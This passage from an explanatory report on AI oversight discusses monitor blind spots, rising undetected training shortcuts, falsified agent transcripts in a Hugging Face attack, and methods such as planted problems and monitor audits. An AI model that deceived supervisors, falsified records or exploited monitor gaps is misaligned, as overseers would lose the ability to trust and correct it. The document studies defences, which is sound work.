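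*ReplayRCA* contains only the kinds of problems its designers built in, such as an outdated refund policy, two customers with the same name, or an important memo with a dull title. Each task has an exact right answer, down to the cent, so the results provide little evidence about work in which nobody has defined success. They also provide little evidence about agents that try to deceive their supervisors, because the agents tested were making honest mistakes.

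A monitor's score can also go out of date even if the monitor stays the same. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned in its reasoning, and no others, would have caught 89 percent of shortcuts at the start of Google's training run but only 64 percent by the end. A company that tested the monitor once, at the start, and kept quoting that score would not know that the share of shortcuts the monitor missed had risen from 11 to 36 percent.

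Canale and Soulis also found that explaining a failure is a different ability from preventing one. They gave some of the same models the complete record of each failed run, told them it had failed, and let them replace any one action. GPT-6.1 Sol produced a benefit of 45 points this way, compared with 31 when supervising live. During live supervision, it often intervened too early, making the agent read another document and then leaving it free to repeat its mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. Still, someone who studies a failed run already knows there is a problem, so practice on famous failures could teach human readers to explain trouble without teaching them to anticipate it.

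None of this shows that people would do better. Scores for human readers also cover only the failures in the test, and so far those scores are lower. The better argument for keeping people involved is that they may make different mistakes. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts, people and GPT-5-mini disagreed 60 percent of the time. That figure means little by itself, since two coin flips would differ half the time, but Xu and colleagues also found a pattern in the errors. People noticed conduct resembling everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while the model detected wrong amounts in routine steps.

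This was hard to exploit. Across all the tasks in the study, most of which did not involve deception, letting people answer when the model seemed unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, too little to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was no guide to which transcripts a person should read.

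## Designing oversight that keeps people able to notice anomalies

If people catch some faults that AI models miss, companies have a reason to keep people involved. But supervising AI may make people worse at catching them, and companies have little evidence about how to prevent that.

### Whether supervising agents wears away the skill

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer." A good supervisor has to know the underlying work, keep track of what the agent is doing and stay skeptical, and people keep these abilities by using them. But the agent does the work, faster than anyone can follow, so the supervisor mostly approves requests. After months of this, the supervisor may be less able to judge the rare request that matters.

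Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. Tired supervisors tend to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training on their approvals would favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later supervisors would then have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without any developer intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has.

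Some studies link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. One study recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some developers also complain that supervising coding agents is mind-numbing.

Most of this concerns people who use AI to get a task done. Mitchell and colleagues reason that an agent's user is also its overseer, which is often true, but they do not present a study that tests whether supervisors notice less over a period of months. Someone who read agents' logs closely every day might get better at noticing problems, so the argument is most convincing for supervisors who mainly click "approve."

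Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. That seems right for the cues in a model's writing, which may not carry over to the next model. But experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, which may reflect some adaptation.

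Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they argue that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor a person's own judgment, and that no display will help a reviewer who is exhausted or never learned the job.

Mitchell and colleagues object to the more radical view that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary, because it assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. Training on people's ratings can't reliably produce such agents if the raters have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also note that regulations currently require oversight, although that does not show that the oversight works.

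### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides such a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance." The company must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely.

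None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

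Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but does not require anyone to prevent it. The bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and working conditions, which the overseer's employer controls. Employers must assign competent people to oversight, but the duty concerning automation bias falls only on the provider. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, which seems unlikely to help someone much when they have hundreds of requests to get through.

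Enforcement will be hard too. A regulator can't prove that an overseer deferred too much to a machine without knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective. Technical standards may eventually help, but the European standards bodies had finished only one of those the Commission requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

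The Act's oversight rules may also not cover many of the agents discussed here. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but a general coding agent probably would not. The paper also finds the oversight rules poorly suited to systems built to run largely on their own.

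So the law sets a goal and leaves the method mostly to companies. The methods below come largely from other fields. A few have had limited trials with AI, but those trials did not test whether people got better at noticing kinds of problems nobody had described to them.

### Reading records at random

The simplest measure is for people to read some raw records that no monitor has flagged. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction p of all records. The chance that one randomly chosen record does *not* contain it is 1 − p, and the chance that n such records all lack it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of meeting the behavior at least once is therefore

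1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior appears in 1 record in 1,000, a person who reads 1,000 records has a 63 percent chance of seeing it. For a 95 percent chance, the person has to read about 3,000, which at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Fifty random transcripts, as many as Anthropic's researchers review in a week, would have a 5 percent chance of including it.

The reader also has to recognize the behavior. If r is the chance of recognizing it in a record that contains it, the formula becomes

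1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ.

A reader who recognizes the behavior half the time needs to read about 6,000 records instead of 3,000. This assumes that the chance of recognizing it in one record doesn't depend on whether the reader missed it in earlier ones. A reader who doesn't know what the behavior looks like, and would miss it every time, won't find it by reading more records.

Random reading works better for common problems, as long as the records are short. About 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained falsified entries, so a random sample of 42 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one falsified transcript. But each transcript would take an estimated 100 hours to read, as discussed earlier, so one person would have needed about two years to read the sample. With records that long, a person can read only passages, and most passages in a falsified transcript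 are genuine.

The Hugging Face investigators have used random samples, but only to check whether their transcripts were complete. Regularly reading random records could plausibly make supervisors better at noticing odd ones, since they would learn what ordinary work looks like, but whether it does is not known. The reading would also take time and, where the records belong to customers, intrude on the customers' privacy.

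### Planting known problems

Even when a bad record reaches a reader, the reader may miss it because bad records are rare. The psychologist Wolfe demonstrated this in 2005 with people searching images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find anything look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

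Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. From this work, Wolfe estimated in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss. He added that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling themselves that the search is important does not fix it.

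One remedy is to plant targets so that they are less rare. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the tendency to miss rare targets, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased detection of them was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

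The bursts matter because spreading planted cases evenly would take far too many of them. If 10 of 1,000 records contain a problem, a company would have to plant another 980 to bring the share up to half. A burst could instead be half an hour of practice before ordinary reading. In a later study, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rays, with banned objects common in the fourth set and rare in the others. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because only one set followed, the study does not show how long the benefit would last.

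*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases led to no more cancers being detected than having two people read each mammogram. Planted cases may also help only with problems like the planted ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. If supervisors do the same, planting runs in which an agent deletes files would keep them alert to deleted files but do little to help them notice a problem nobody thought to plant.

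Planted problems are more clearly useful for measuring attention. Anthropic used them this way when it showed its testers a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors routinely and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest testing the agents, for example by asking one to summarize a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. Because planted errors have known right answers, they could also help a regulator judge whether oversight is effective.

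Measuring how often supervisors catch planted problems takes many cases. If a supervisor catches 14 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Someone also has to keep the results. The US government's audit office recommended that the airport security agency collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyze them nationally (GAO, 2016). Supervisors who know that some problems are planted may dismiss a real one as a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against the supervisors.

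### Judging first and working unaided

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the machine's. The best evidence for this comes from the studies of blood bank technologists and veterinary radiologists, in which experts judged single cases.

A supervisor can't do an agent's whole task first, but could write down expectations before opening the summary, such as how long the task should take, which files the agent should need to change and what would be surprising. If Anthropic's researchers had written down how many new techniques they expected each day, they might have opened the agents' notebook sooner. This would take a few minutes per task, but the idea is an extrapolation from the studies of single cases. It may also be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to keep them from over-relying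 on AI.

They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to run the process by hand for part of a shift. A supervisor of coding agents would need to practice writing and debugging programs, and reading full logs without a summary. Both take hours of staff time, which the employer bought the agents to save.

We don't yet know how much unaided practice is enough. If AI software caused the drop in the Polish endoscopists' unaided detection, their regular unaided work did not prevent it. Practice without feedback may not help much.

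### Training with experts' recorded judgments

Klein's company, ShadowBox, sells a training method meant to provide that feedback without an expert in the room. A trainee reads about a difficult case, stopping at several points to rank a few options, such as which cue to watch or what to do next, and write down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts' reasons are probably the most useful part, because they can draw attention to something the trainee read but thought unimportant, like the falling temperature in the neonatal ward.

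Klein's group has tested the method mainly with military trainees, whose rankings moved closer to the experts' rankings after training. This measures only agreement with the experts, so it is only as good as their judgment. The group also has a commercial interest in the result.

The format would suit AI transcripts, since a case can stop just before an agent does something questionable. If the sabotage in a case were staged, the right answer would be known, so trainees would not simply learn the experts' mistakes. Choosing the panel would be harder. Nurses with 20 years on a ward are easy to find, but few people have read agents' transcripts for even two years, and nobody has shown which of them are good at it. The cases would also need replacing as models change.

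Trainees could learn to notice anomalies by studying what is normal. Most training for baggage screeners instead teaches them to recognize threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognize 14 categories of safe items, then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively by looking for whatever did not belong.

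This is closer to what the fire captain did than learning a list of dangers, because he was comparing the room with the house fires he knew. It also doesn't require the trainer to foresee every threat. But the contents of hand luggage fall into a fairly small number of categories, whereas an agent can complete the same task in many legitimate ways, so a supervisor trained like this might flag many unusual but harmless approaches. No one has tried the method on transcripts, and it would probably work best for agents that do the same kind of job every day.

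### Summaries that show trends and gaps

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a person overseeing agents needs a summary of their goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. Such a summary could still omit what has stopped happening. When Anthropic's agents stopped looking for new techniques, an accurate account of their recent actions would have listed plenty of work on the old ones. A daily count of new techniques tried, such as 6, 5, 0, 0 (invented numbers), would have shown the change.

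A summary can also state what it does not cover. If the Hugging Face investigators' incomplete chart had been labeled "based on 800 of 1,300 transcripts" (again, an invented figure), they would have had a reason to ask about the rest. A summary can likewise report that a monitor was switched off for part of the week. Ordinary software can get this information directly from the logs, so it doesn't depend on the judgment of the model that writes the summary.

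Links to the original records let a supervisor check a summary's claims quickly. Anthropic's reviewers already read reports on its customers that cite the underlying interactions. But links only help supervisors check what the summary mentions. Each summary could also include a few passages chosen at random from the log, to give readers a chance of noticing what it omits. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs afterward to find where an agent's account differs from its actions.

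The evidence for showing trends comes from warships and control rooms, where officers and operators used displays of altitude or of water flowing in and out. Those quantities were obviously important. With an agent, someone has to guess which counts will matter, and each extra line makes the summary longer and more likely to be skimmed. The designers would have to test whether people notice more with a summary that includes these counts than with an ordinary one of the same length.

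### A second analyst from another developer

An AI analyst may share blind spots with the agents it reads about, so a company could give the same records to AI analysts from two developers and have a person review the cases on which they disagree. If the analysts read 10,000 transcripts and disagreed about 200, the person would review those 200. This selection doesn't rely on either model's confidence, which was a poor guide in the tests of deception by Xu and colleagues.

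Some disagreements on the list will only reflect different readings of a definition. The list also leaves out cases where both analysts made the same mistake. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may miss some of the same things. The person should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the analysts agreed, or the agreement will look more reassuring than it is.

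Running two analysts roughly doubles the computing cost. A company may also refuse to send confidential records to a competitor, although it can run a downloadable model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did. This measure has not yet been tested, and the case for it rests on reasoning about independent errors. In a first test, several developers' models and a few people could write separate accounts of the same incidents from the Hugging Face transcripts.

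### Auditing the monitors instead

All of these measures take skilled people's time, which some would rather spend on the monitors. Foster treats human attention as a scarce resource, to be divided among many agents with help from automated supervisors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behavior over many tasks and then redesign or retrain it. Those who object to these measures would leave most real-time oversight to software and have people concentrate on systemic oversight.

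In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught few of the commands that the automated check missed. An hour spent approving requests would therefore have prevented almost nothing, whereas an hour spent finding out why the check missed those commands could improve it for every user. Foster adds that designers can rule out some harms with a small, fixed mechanism outside the agent, such as a spending limit the agent cannot change, so that nobody has to watch for them.

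The objection seems right for problems that people can specify in advance. But auditing a monitor uses several of the same methods. An auditor can plant known problems in the monitor's input and count how many it catches. This takes little expertise in reading transcripts, but it only covers problems somebody has thought of. To look for others, the auditor has to read records that the monitor passed as harmless.

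If a careful auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen records that a monitor has passed and finds nothing wrong, problems the auditor would recognize probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 passed records. A million passed records could still contain up to about 1,000 such cases, and the audit can't rule out problems the auditor would not recognize. A company that moves its people from approving requests to auditing monitors will need fewer of them, but some must still be able to spot problems in a raw record, and they will need regular practice to keep that skill.
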